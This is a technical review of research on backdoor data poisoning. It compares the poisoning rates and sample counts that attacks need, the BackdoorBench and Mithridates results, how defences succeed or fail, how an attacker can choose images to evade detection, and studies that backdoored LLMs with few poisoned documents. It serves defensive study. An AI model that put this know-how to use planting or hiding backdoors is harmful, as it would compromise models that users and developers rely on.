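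Comparing several attacks under the same training process is a fairer test of their difficulty. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this on CIFAR-10 and measured each attack's resistance point, defined in practice as the poisoning rate at which backdoor accuracy reaches half its maximum. The simplest backdoor, a large patch covering 5 percent of the image, needed 0.006 percent of the data, or 3 images. A strong clean-label attack needed 0.018 percent (9 images), a single-pixel trigger 0.194 percent (97 images), and a pattern that changed size and position 0.256 percent (128 images).

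The moving pattern, which represented the changing appearance of a physical object, took about 40 times as many images as the patch, which supports the claim that harder triggers need more data. But all four rates were below 0.3 percent, and the clean-label attack needed fewer images than the single pixel did. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the attacks, and half of maximum accuracy is a lower threshold than the 90 percent or more targeted in many papers, so other versions would need higher rates. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a complex trigger by itself requires 10 or 30 percent.

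### Whether a survey supports 10 and 30 percent as typical

The claim that 10 and 30 percent are standard comes from *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023), a study of driving data. It calls them "typical ratios used in computer vision" and cites the survey by Cinà and colleagues.

The survey only partly supports this. Its overview sorts attacks by the share of the training set they poison, as small (up to 10 percent), medium (up to 30 percent) or high (above 30 percent). The 10 and 30 percent figures are therefore category boundaries. An attack in the medium category might use 12 percent or 28 percent, and an attack at 0.05 percent is in the same category as one at 10 percent. The categories alone don't show whether many papers, or any, used 30 percent.

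*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* provides better evidence with its count of the survey's backdoor papers. In that count, rates between 10 and 30 percent were typical, but 30 percent was the upper limit and not necessarily a common choice. It is unclear how the count treated papers at exactly 10 percent, which the survey would class as small. Kathrin Grosse was a lead author of both the survey and the driving study, so she may have known the individual rates, but the survey's categories don't show them.

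The survey's categories refer to the share of the whole training set that is poisoned. Barni and colleagues altered 30 percent of one digit class, which is 3 percent of the whole set, so their attack belongs in the small category. Messaoud and colleagues report the percentage of all training scenarios altered, so their 30 percent is ten times the share altered in the digit attack.

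## BackdoorBench: five poisoning rates tested against defences

Poisoning rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers also differ in their networks, datasets and training procedures. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues complained that researchers had tested attacks with identical goals under inconsistent conditions, and found that the results were highly sensitive to those conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues removed some of these differences in *BackdoorBench* (2022), a benchmark that runs many attacks on image classifiers with the same networks and data. They ran each attack at rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 percent, with and without defences.

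Without a defence, attack success usually rose with the poisoning rate. With some defences, attack success rose and then fell, so a model poisoned at 10 percent could have a weaker backdoor after the defence than one poisoned at 5 percent.

### Design of the benchmark

The 2022 edition of BackdoorBench had eight attacks and nine defences. Wu and colleagues tested each attack against every defence and with no defence, at five poisoning rates on four datasets and five networks, for a total of 8,000 evaluations. The January 2024 edition had 16 attacks and 27 defences, and the July 2024 edition had 20 and 32. The main experiments in both 2024 editions used only 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences.

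The 2024 editions also replaced most of the networks and reduced their number from five to four. Some of the original five were poor classifiers even without poisoning, so testing backdoors on them would be of little use for understanding the networks people use. EfficientNet-B3, for example, was only 65 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, while all four networks in the July 2024 edition were at least 92 percent accurate.

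The four datasets are CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes; GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs; and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A given poisoning rate is not equivalent across these datasets. The table compares them at the lowest and highest rates, assuming that the attacker relabels images from other classes and that each class is of average size for its dataset.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Poisoned images at 0.1% / 10% | Poisoned share of the target label at 0.1% / 10% |
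|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 50 / 5,000 | 1% / 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 50 / 5,000 | 9% / 91% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 43 | 39 / 3,921 | 4% / 81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 100 / 10,000 | 17% / 95% |

At a 10 percent poisoning rate, half of the images with the target label in CIFAR-10 are genuine, compared with one in twenty in Tiny ImageNet. A clean-label attack that alters existing images cannot reach 10 percent on most of these datasets because it can poison only images from the target class. One class makes up 1 percent of CIFAR-100 and 0.5 percent of Tiny ImageNet.

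This is probably one reason the 2024 results are incomplete. Twelve attacks, 16 defences, five rates, four datasets and four networks would give 15,360 combinations, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492. Another likely reason is that three of the defences need batch normalisation layers, which two of the networks lack.

As well as attack success and clean accuracy, the benchmark includes a combined score for each defence, the defence effectiveness rate:

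DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If attack success or accuracy rises after the defence, DER counts the fall as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that completely removes a backdoor with 100 percent success, without reducing accuracy, scores 1. If the backdoor had only 20 percent success before the defence, removing it just as completely scores 0.6. Low-rate attacks often start with low success, so DER is a poor way to compare defences across poisoning rates. For that comparison, Wu and colleagues used the attack success that remains after the defence.

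### Attack success without a defence

Wu and colleagues compared the five rates on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, a common image network. Without a defence, attack success rose with the rate in most cases. At higher rates, the backdoor also responded to a wider range of triggers, such as a patch in a different position from the one used in training.

BackdoorBench helps explain the rise by recording the size and direction of weight updates during training for Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Poisoned images all push the network towards one label, so their updates point in similar directions, while clean images push it towards ten different labels. The updates from poisoned images were also larger. But at a rate of 0.1 percent there are only 50 poisoned images, and their combined effect on the weights is small. At higher rates the network learned the poisoned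 images faster and was less likely to forget them later in training.

The poisoning rate made little difference to the success of the simple patch trigger from *BadNets*. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, the attacker controlled 1, 5 or 10 percent of the training data and put the patch on a tenth of those images, giving overall poisoning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent. When the attacker chose the images at random, the success rates were 97.2, 98.4 and 99.9 percent. The lowest rate amounts to 50 poisoned images, and raising it a hundredfold, from the bottom to the top of the BackdoorBench range, could add less than three points to the success rate.

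### When a higher rate leaves a weaker backdoor

With defences in place, the effect of the poisoning rate depended on how the defence worked. The table summarises the trends on CIFAR-10.

| Defences | Method | Attack success as the rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| AC, SS, D-BR, D-ST, DBD | Filter out training images that look poisoned | Rises in most cases |
| CLP | Removes suspicious neurons without using any data | Rises in most cases |
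| Fine-tuning, FP, NAD, NC | Train the finished model further on a small clean set, some with extra steps | Rises, then falls sharply |
| ANP, I-BAU | Repeatedly search for signs of the backdoor, then remove neurons or retrain | Fairly low at all rates, except for a few attacks |
| ABL | Isolates images that the network learns unusually fast, then makes it unlearn them | Can fall at high rates |
| EP, BNP | Remove neurons with unusual activity | Varies between attacks |

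Filtering fails at high poisoning rates because it misses more poisoned images. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of them. At a 0.1 percent rate on CIFAR-10, it leaves 5, which may be too few for a working backdoor. At a 10 percent rate, it leaves 500, which is enough for a simple trigger. Removing neurons with CLP also gets harder at high rates, probably because the backdoor involves more neurons and the defender cannot remove them all without reducing accuracy.

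After fine-tuning, attack success rises and then falls as the poisoning rate increases. Low success at the lowest rates doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning worked, because some backdoors barely worked at those rates before it. The fall at high rates is more surprising, since the undefended attack is strongest there.

### Fine-tuning at 5 and 10 percent

Wu and colleagues examined the fall using the label-consistent attack by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, a clean-label attack that makes images harder to classify before adding the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on clean images equal to 5 percent of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning changed the network's internal activity on poisoned images much more at a poisoning rate of 10 percent than at 5 percent, and the backdoor grew much weaker.

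The likely explanation is how well each model already classified the defender's clean images. Before fine-tuning, the model poisoned at 5 percent got 99 percent of them right, making about 25 errors on the 2,500 images. Images that a model already classifies confidently produce almost no update, so the weights hardly moved and the backdoor survived. The model poisoned at 10 percent got only 92 percent right, making about 200 errors. Correcting these required larger changes to the weights, which also disrupted the backdoor.

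This example is less general than it looks, because on CIFAR-10 a clean-label attack at 10 percent poisons every training image in the target class. At 5 percent, half of those images are still clean, but at 10 percent the model never sees a clean image of the class and may well fail to recognise one without the trigger. About 250 of the defender's 2,500 images should belong to the target class, so nearly all of the 200 errors could be on those images. If so, fine-tuning worked because it gave the model its first clean examples of the class.

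A dirty-label attack at 10 percent doesn't have this effect, because the target class keeps its genuine images. Wu and colleagues saw the rise and fall for fine-tuning defences in general, so the missing class probably doesn't fully explain it. But their detailed measurements don't show how much a dirty-label backdoor would weaken between 5 and 10 percent.

### A clearer signal for the defender

A high poisoning rate can also make the poisoned images easier to find. Networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary objects, and anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on this. Early in training it isolates the images with the lowest loss, and later it trains the network to unlearn them.

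In the label-consistent attack at 5 percent, Wu and colleagues found that none of the 500 images ABL isolated were poisoned, whereas a random selection would have included about 25. The poisoned images were evidently harder to learn than many clean ones at that stage, which fits the attack's design. ABL therefore unlearned only clean images and left the backdoor in place. At 10 percent, all 500 isolated images were poisoned, so ABL had the right images to unlearn, even though they were only a tenth of the poisoned images in the training set.

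ANP, which removes neurons whose small disturbances have an unusually large effect on the output, showed a smaller difference. Against SIG, the clean-label attack by Barni and colleagues, it removed 328 neurons at a 5 percent poisoning rate and 466 at 10 percent. After the defence, the poisoned images still formed a cluster in the network's internal features at 5 percent but had separated at 10 percent, a sign that the backdoor had broken down.

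Wu and colleagues conclude that a higher poisoning rate increases the difference between poisoned and clean images, which a defender can exploit. However, all three of their detailed examples compare clean-label attacks at 5 and 10 percent on CIFAR-10, where the higher rate poisons every image in the target class. These examples support the claim that a defence can reverse the usual effect of the poisoning rate, but not a general rule that 10 percent is worse for the attacker than 5 percent. Against defences that filter the data, the higher rate was usually still better for the attacker.

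A low rate does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive defences either. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* tested attacks with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (0.2 percent) against four defences. Spectral signatures (SS in the previous table) looks for outliers among the training images, STRIP looks for triggered inputs when the model is in use, and Neural Cleanse (NC) tries to reconstruct the trigger. The table gives attack success for two triggers and two ways of choosing which images to poison.

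| Defence | Patch, random images | Patch, boundary images | Blended, random images | Blended, boundary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 93.6% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.5% | 20.2% | 43.7% | 55.7% |
| STRIP | 0.4% | 23.7% | 54.7% | 60.6% |
| ABL | 16.8% | 31.3% | 57.2% | 65.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.1% | 24.6% | 82.5% | 81.7% |

With randomly chosen images, the patch was the stronger attack when no defence was used, but much the weaker against any of the four defences. ABL failed against the label-consistent attack at a 5 percent poisoning rate, yet it cut the patch's success rate to 17 percent at a poisoning rate 25 times lower. The backdoor's survival therefore depended heavily on the type of trigger, and the poisoning rate alone would not have predicted it. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast at a 5 percent poisoning rate, where most defences easily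 removed the *BadNets* patch but did worse against Blended on all four datasets.

### Which images the attacker poisons

Most researchers choose the images to poison at random. Wu and colleagues note that attack success can then vary widely when they repeat the same experiment. To measure the effect of the choice, they trained a classifier on clean data and used its predictions to select images in three other ways:

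- The least-confidence method picks images to whose correct label the classifier gives the lowest probability.
- The maximum-entropy method picks images for which the classifier spreads its probability most evenly across all the classes.
- The minimum-margin method picks images for which the classifier's top two classes are closest in probability.

BackdoorBench compares four methods of choosing which images to poison, using four attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At a 1 percent poisoning rate, random and minimum-margin selection generally gave higher attack success than the other two methods. At 10 percent, most methods did about equally well. That rate gives 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, enough for the network to learn the trigger whichever images carry it, but with 500 a poor selection can weaken the attack. Comparing two attacks at a low rate therefore requires using the same selection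 method for both and repeating the runs several times.

An attacker may also choose images to avoid detection, which was the aim of the "boundary" method in the table. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* describes how randomly chosen images tend to be typical of their original class, so once relabelled as the target class, they stand out from that class's genuine images in the network's internal features. The boundary method instead picks images that a separate classifier rates as almost as likely to belong to the target class as to their own. For example, a ship that looks rather like an aeroplane is less conspicuous under the label "aeroplane" than an ordinary ship.

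This choice makes the attack somewhat less successful when there is no defence. With 100 images, boundary selection lowered the patch's success rate from 99.9 to 93.6 percent, but raised it from 0.5 to 20.2 percent against spectral signatures. The gains were smaller for Blended, and random selection was slightly better against Neural Cleanse. Attackers could therefore improve their results against most of the defences without poisoning more images.

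With boundary selection, poisoning more images raised the patch's success, both with and without defences. In the experiment with limited access to the data, random selection still did better without a defence at poisoning rates of 0.1 and 1 percent.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | ABL | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 91.8% | 18.7% | 27.4% | 23.7% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 93.6% | 20.2% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
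| 250 (0.5%) | 96.7% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| 500 (1%) | 98.4% | 24.2% | 34.8% | 30.6% |

There is no reversal below 1 percent here, at least for these three defences. The gains from extra images are modest, perhaps partly because a larger selection has to include images further from the boundary, which are easier to detect. The exact figures also need some caution, because when the attacker could choose only from a tenth of the training set, boundary selection with 500 images had a success rate of 93.7 percent without a defence, nearly five points below the figure in the table.

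### Rates in later comparisons

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) used a modified version of the BackdoorBench software to test 16 defences against eight attacks, in 122,236 experiments. It kept the benchmark's poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent, citing the benchmark's findings, and dropped 0.1 and 0.5 percent. It also varied how much data the defender had, which matters for methods such as fine-tuning that need clean images.

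The 2023 *SoK* comparison of trigger designs tested only rates of 0.5 to 2 percent, to keep them realistic. This range overlaps with BackdoorBench's only between 1 and 2 percent. Tests at 5 and 10 percent can reveal defences that fail as the number of poisoned images grows, and attacks that become easier to remove. They are less useful for judging protection against an outsider who can insert only a few images. Wu and colleagues list defending against weak attacks at low rates as an open challenge. On CIFAR-10, a test that starts at 1 percent gives the attacker at least 500 poisoned images.

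## The lowest rate that works as a property of the training pipeline: Mithridates

BackdoorBench compares many attacks on the same networks and data. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead keep the attack the same and vary the training. They ask how much of the data an attacker would have to poison before a model trained in a particular way learns a backdoor. That share is a property of the defender's pipeline, which consists of the data, the network and the hyperparameters (settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs, or passes through the data). The method is meant for engineers who are not security specialists and don't know which attack to expect.

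### Reading a resistance point off a curve

The engineer trains models on copies of the data poisoned at different rates, then measures each model's backdoor accuracy, which is the attack success rate on held-out inputs that all carry the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models per audit, at rates rising exponentially from 0.001 to 1 percent, and plotted backdoor accuracy against poisoning rate.

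Most models reach 100 percent backdoor accuracy if the poisoning rate is high enough, so pipelines differ in how high the rate must be before accuracy rises. The resistance point is the poisoning rate at the curve's inflection point, where backdoor accuracy stops climbing faster and faster and begins to climb more slowly. As a shortcut, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the rate at which backdoor accuracy is midway between its lowest and highest values.

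The shortcut needs care when there are only two classes. An unpoisoned model may already give the attacker's label to half of the triggered inputs because half of them belong to that class. The midpoint between 50 and 100 percent is 75 percent, but the formula in *Mithridates* takes half the difference, which is 25 percent, and the curve never goes that low. The midpoint and half the difference agree only if an unpoisoned model almost never gives the attacker's label.

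### The primitive sub-task

Nobody can draw a curve for every backdoor, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov draw one for a backdoor designed to be easy to learn. This "primitive sub-task" links a random pattern covering 5 percent of the input to a single label. In a photograph the pattern is a strip of noise, and in a text it is a meaningless token repeated many times. The pattern is easy to see, and the labels are plainly wrong.

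A larger trigger needs fewer poisoned examples, so setting the trigger size at 5 percent of the input affects the result. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose this size because an attacker who can cover that much of an input does not need to poison the training data. Adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to mislead a trained model, cover 2 to 10 percent of an image and work on models trained on clean data, so a backdoor with such a large trigger is "pointless".

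A realistic attacker would use a smaller trigger, hide it, keep the labels plausible or teach the model a more complicated response. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that each of these changes gives the model less to learn from and so requires more poisoned examples. If they are right, the resistance point of the primitive sub-task is a lower bound on the poisoning rate that any realistic backdoor needs, including backdoors not yet invented.

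### Searching for more resistant settings

Engineers already use automated searches to find the hyperparameters that give the best accuracy. Mithridates adds a second goal to that search:

1. Find settings that give good accuracy on the ordinary task.
2. Measure the resistance point of the primitive sub-task under those settings.
3. Poison the data with the primitive sub-task at twice that rate, and search for settings that keep ordinary accuracy high and backdoor accuracy low.
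4. Measure the resistance point again under the new settings.

If the poisoning rate in the third step were below the resistance point, the model would not learn the backdoor even under the old settings, so the search would have nothing to improve. If the rate were far above that point, the search could block the backdoor only by ruining the model's ordinary accuracy. After the search, the engineer trains the production model on the original data with the new settings.

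Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on four image datasets with the network ResNet-18, and on one text dataset, RTE, with the language model BERT. The RTE task is to decide whether one passage follows from another. The numbers of poisoned examples in the table are calculated from the rates.

| Dataset | Training examples | Resistance point | Poisoned examples | Gain | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
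| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| RTE (text) | 2,490 | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× | 70.2% → 68.9% |

*Mithridates* summarises the gain as three to five times, though the gain on ImageNet was below three. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The CIFAR-10 gain is the largest but also the least precise, because its baseline is only three images. If the first audit had found four, the gain would have been 4 times instead of 5.3.

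The new settings also raised resistance to more realistic backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point roughly tripled for a single-pixel trigger and for a pattern that changes size and position, and it rose by a factor of 3.7 for a strong clean-label attack. For a backdoor that gives different labels to different kinds of input, it rose from 0.053 to 0.143 percent, a factor of 2.7.

In an analysis of the CIFAR-10 search, momentum (how much of the previous updates carries over into the next), random label noise, batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimiser were about equally important for resistance. Most of these settings affect how readily a model fits small, unusual parts of its data, such as a few poisoned images. In a small test on Fashion-MNIST, a search that also covered the network's design raised the resistance point by a factor of 6.9 and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

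Larger increases in the resistance point greatly reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 74.5 percent with a ninefold increase and to 46.9 percent with a hundredfold increase. The hundredfold increase brought the single-pixel trigger's resistance point to 9.4 percent, close to the rate in *BadNets*.

The small average losses in accuracy can also hide larger losses on rare classes, because a model that fails to learn from a few poisoned images may also fail to learn from a few genuine ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90 percent of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and found that the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. They suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as a third goal of the search. For a company whose rare cases matter most, such as a maker of driving systems, the lost accuracy could outweigh the added resistance to poisoning.

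### Does the easy task bound optimised attacks?

Some attackers calculate their triggers instead of drawing them at random, which might make a backdoor easier to learn than the primitive sub-task. Narcissus is one such attack, but its published rate of 0.05 percent, or 25 CIFAR-10 images, is well above the three images that the primitive sub-task needed.

The strong clean-label attack in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own tests was a version of Narcissus with a more visible trigger. Under the resistant settings, it needed 33 images instead of 9, while the primitive sub-task needed 16. The bound therefore still held, but the margin shrank from three times to two.

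The optimised trigger seems mainly to make up for the disadvantage of using correct labels. *Narcissus* (2022) compares the attack with two simple dirty-label attacks, which were about as successful with 25 poisoned images. The success of Narcissus also depends on which images carry the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* repeated the attack and found that it succeeded 56 percent of the time with randomly chosen images, 90 percent with images that are hard to classify and 13 percent with easy ones.

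A few-shot attack by Hayase and Oh comes closer to the bound than *Mithridates* suggests. On CIFAR-10, it needs about 8 images, while the primitive sub-task needs 3. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack an order of magnitude weaker because it needs 0.08 percent of the data against 0.006 percent, but the 0.08 percent refers to a dataset with only two of the labels, which contains 10,000 images. The attacker must also have access to at least a quarter of the training data.

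In theory, one poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear models and, under further conditions, for a common type of neural network. Their attacker does not know the individual training examples, only general facts such as how many there are and how large they can be. For a linear classifier, the proof has the attacker add one example that points in a random direction and is very large. If *n* is the number of clean examples, *R* the size of the largest and τ the greatest overlap (cosine similarity) between any of them and the poisoned one, the poisoned example needs a size of a little over

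*n*τ*R*

Together, the clean examples can pull the classifier against the poisoned one by an amount proportional to *n*τ*R*, and the single poisoned example has to outweigh that pull. With 10,000 clean examples and an overlap of 0.1, it would have to be about 1,000 times as large as the largest clean example, although much smaller poisoned examples worked in experiments.

This result shows that the primitive sub-task does not set a bound for every attack. The attacker in the proof compensates for the low poison count by making the example very large, and Peinemann and colleagues do not examine whether a defender would notice the size. The primitive sub-task keeps its pattern within the normal range of pixel values, where no single image could be 1,000 times larger than the others.

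Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the bound empirical and exclude two kinds of attack from it: those whose triggers are designed using knowledge of the model, and those that make the model misclassify one particular input, which may need only one poisoned example. Within those limits, the evidence for the bound is that four strengthened attacks on CIFAR-10 all needed more images than the primitive sub-task. No one has shown that a random pattern is the easiest 5 percent trigger to learn, so the measured resistance point is best treated as a good estimate of the minimum, with some margin for error.

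### Comparing resistance points across datasets

RTE is more resistant than ImageNet by poisoning rate but less resistant by number of poisoned examples. An attacker needs to poison 0.402 percent of RTE, a hundred times the 0.004 percent needed for ImageNet, but this amounts to about 10 examples for RTE and 51 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have similar rates, but their counts differ by a factor of 17.

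Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the differences between datasets to the tasks and the training. Fashion-MNIST uses small, simple images, and the CelebA model had already been trained on other data. The models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet learned more complex tasks from scratch and were easier to poison. This may partly explain the differences, but the percentages also fall as datasets get larger, regardless of the task. If a model must be trained on a trigger a fixed number of times to learn it, a larger dataset will have a lower resistance point even if its pipeline is no weaker.

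*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of such an effect in models that write short descriptions of computer code. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, two of the models did not learn the backdoor from a dataset of 10,000 examples, one of which was poisoned. At the same rate in a dataset of 200,000, with 20 poisoned examples, the backdoors worked. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) also found that, for a fixed number of poisoned examples, success hardly changed with the size of the dataset.

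The number of poisoned examples is not a universal measure either. With 20 poisoned examples, a fixed trigger worked on one of the code models more than 70 percent of the time when the dataset had 100,000 to 300,000 examples, but about 2 percent of the time with the full set of 454,451. Resistance points are therefore most useful for comparing two configurations on the same dataset, as Mithridates does, because a rate and a count then give the same ranking. For comparisons between datasets, a paper should report both the rate and the count.

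### The same attack at the same rate

The Mithridates search varied the training settings while keeping the poisoned data fixed. On CIFAR-10, about six poisoned images were enough for the model to learn the backdoor under some settings, but backdoor accuracy was almost zero under the most resistant ones. On ImageNet, backdoor accuracy fell from 70 to 25 percent. A claim that an attack "works at 0.01 percent" is therefore incomplete without the training settings. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) likewise found that success depends on the poisoned fraction, the trigger size and the complexity of the model, which the hyperparameters control.

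Batch size strongly affected backdoor success in the code models. With 10 poisoned examples out of 10,000, a rate of 0.1 percent, Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate above 80 percent when each update used one example and below 5 percent when it used 32. A poisoned example determines the whole update in a batch of one but is combined with clean examples in a larger batch. However, the larger batches also meant fewer updates, about 3,000 over ten epochs instead of 100,000. One of the three models hardly learned its ordinary task in that time, so some of the apparent resistance was probably due to undertraining.

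More epochs can strengthen or weaken a backdoor. At a rate of 0.05 percent, or five poisoned examples, two of the code models showed almost no backdoor in the first three epochs. In the third model, the success rate with a fixed trigger was over 90 percent after four epochs but only about 25 percent after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model had begun to memorise the five examples whole and no longer recognised the trigger in other code. At a rate of 5 percent, the success rate was above 99 percent after one epoch, so training length made little difference.

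In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the updates, so the attacker's share is usually measured as the fraction of devices that are compromised. Mithridates raised the resistance point on CIFAR-10 from 4 to 9 percent of participants. This result assumes that a compromised device can alter its data but not its training. Lachnit and Karame (2025) object in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* that a real attacker could also change the device's hyperparameters in response to those the defender chooses. In one of their attacks, doubling the malicious devices' learning rate raised backdoor accuracy by about 11 points. The objection does not apply to an attacker who only contributes data to a central training run.

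The defender's settings made a large difference even against attackers who adapt. With 10 percent of devices compromised, raising the honest devices' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest backdoor accuracy the attackers could reach by 4 to 52 points, depending on the attack. A learning rate of 0.2 already improved resistance without much loss of clean accuracy. Smaller batches on the honest devices also weakened the backdoors, the opposite of the result for code models. In federated learning, smaller batches give the honest devices more updates to counteract the attacker, whereas in central training they also help the model learn the poisoned examples.

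These settings can also distort published results. Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 papers on federated backdoors and found that most gave no clear rationale for the honest devices' hyperparameters. In the experiments for one attack, A3FL, the honest devices' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it constant, the backdoor accuracy remaining after the attack was about 42 percent lower, and clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7 percent.

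## A fixed number of poisoned samples: image–caption models and language models

If a backdoor needs a fixed percentage of poisoned samples, an attacker must supply ten times as many when the dataset is ten times larger. With a fixed number, the same count is enough for the larger dataset, and the poisoning rate falls tenfold. Experiments with captioned images and with text mostly support a fixed number, although that number depends on the trigger, the task and the training settings.

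### Three hundred images in 50,000 or 3 million

Xinyun Chen and colleagues gave the size of their 2017 face-recognition attack as a number of poisoned images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis went further and kept the number fixed while the dataset grew. They attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns from images with captions and has no fixed list of labels. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each caption. Training makes the lists for a matching image and caption more similar. To classify a photograph, the user compares its list with those for captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

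The poisoned examples were images with a small checkerboard patch, paired with captions that mentioned the target class. With 300 of them in a collection of 3 million, the attack succeeded about half the time.

Measuring attack success took roughly 10,000 hours of processor time, because each setting required 32 trained models. To compare dataset sizes, Carlini and Terzis used a measure that needs less computation, the backdoor z-score. It takes the average similarity between pairs of images that both carry the patch, subtracts the average similarity between ordinary pairs, and scales the difference by how much similarity varies among ordinary pairs. In the 3-million-image collection with 300 poisoned images, the average similarity was 0.78 for patched pairs and about 0.1 for ordinary ones, a gap of about five standard deviations. Images that the network represents similarly usually get the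 same label, but the z-score does not measure whether that label is the attacker's.

The table converts their counts into rates.

| Poisoned images | In 50,000 | In 1 million | In 2 million | In 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6%, works | 0.03%, works | 0.015%, works | 0.01%, works |
| 75 | 0.15%, works | 0.0075%, works | 0.0038%, weaker | 0.0025%, weaker |

With 300 poisoned images, the z-score hardly changed while the poisoning rate fell by a factor of 60. That is hard to explain if the backdoor needs a fixed percentage. With 75 images, however, the backdoor weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that there is a threshold number of poisoned images above which an attacker no longer needs to worry about the size of the dataset.

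The results could also mean that the attack needs a minimum poisoning rate, not a minimum number of poisoned images. The lowest rate tested with 300 images was 0.01 percent, and 75 images still worked at 0.0075 percent. The 300-image attack was therefore never tested at a rate as low as the one at which the 75-image attack began to weaken. It might also weaken in a dataset of 8 or 12 million, and a test at that size would have distinguished between the two explanations.

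The count also depended on where the patch appeared. With 75 images, a patch fixed in one corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a randomly placed patch gave almost zero. With more than 300 images, random placement worked much better than a fixed corner, and the patch then triggered the backdoor anywhere in the image. Larger networks learned the backdoor more reliably. A network with 1 million parameters (adjustable weights) never learned it, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

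### Seventy-two language models

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Larger models usually train on more text. Earlier research on poisoning this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups. In each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents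 at random through the text, and they ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study at this stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse such requests obeys them even without the trigger.

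To detect gibberish, the team measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and took the difference in perplexity. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. The difference is averaged over passages, so unlike an attack success rate, it does not give the share of passages on which the backdoor worked.

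The backdoor worked in every set-up with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but in none with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the training text can be calculated from their number and the size of the dataset.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Backdoor learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
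| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 250 | 0.0018% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 100 | 0.00006% | No |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

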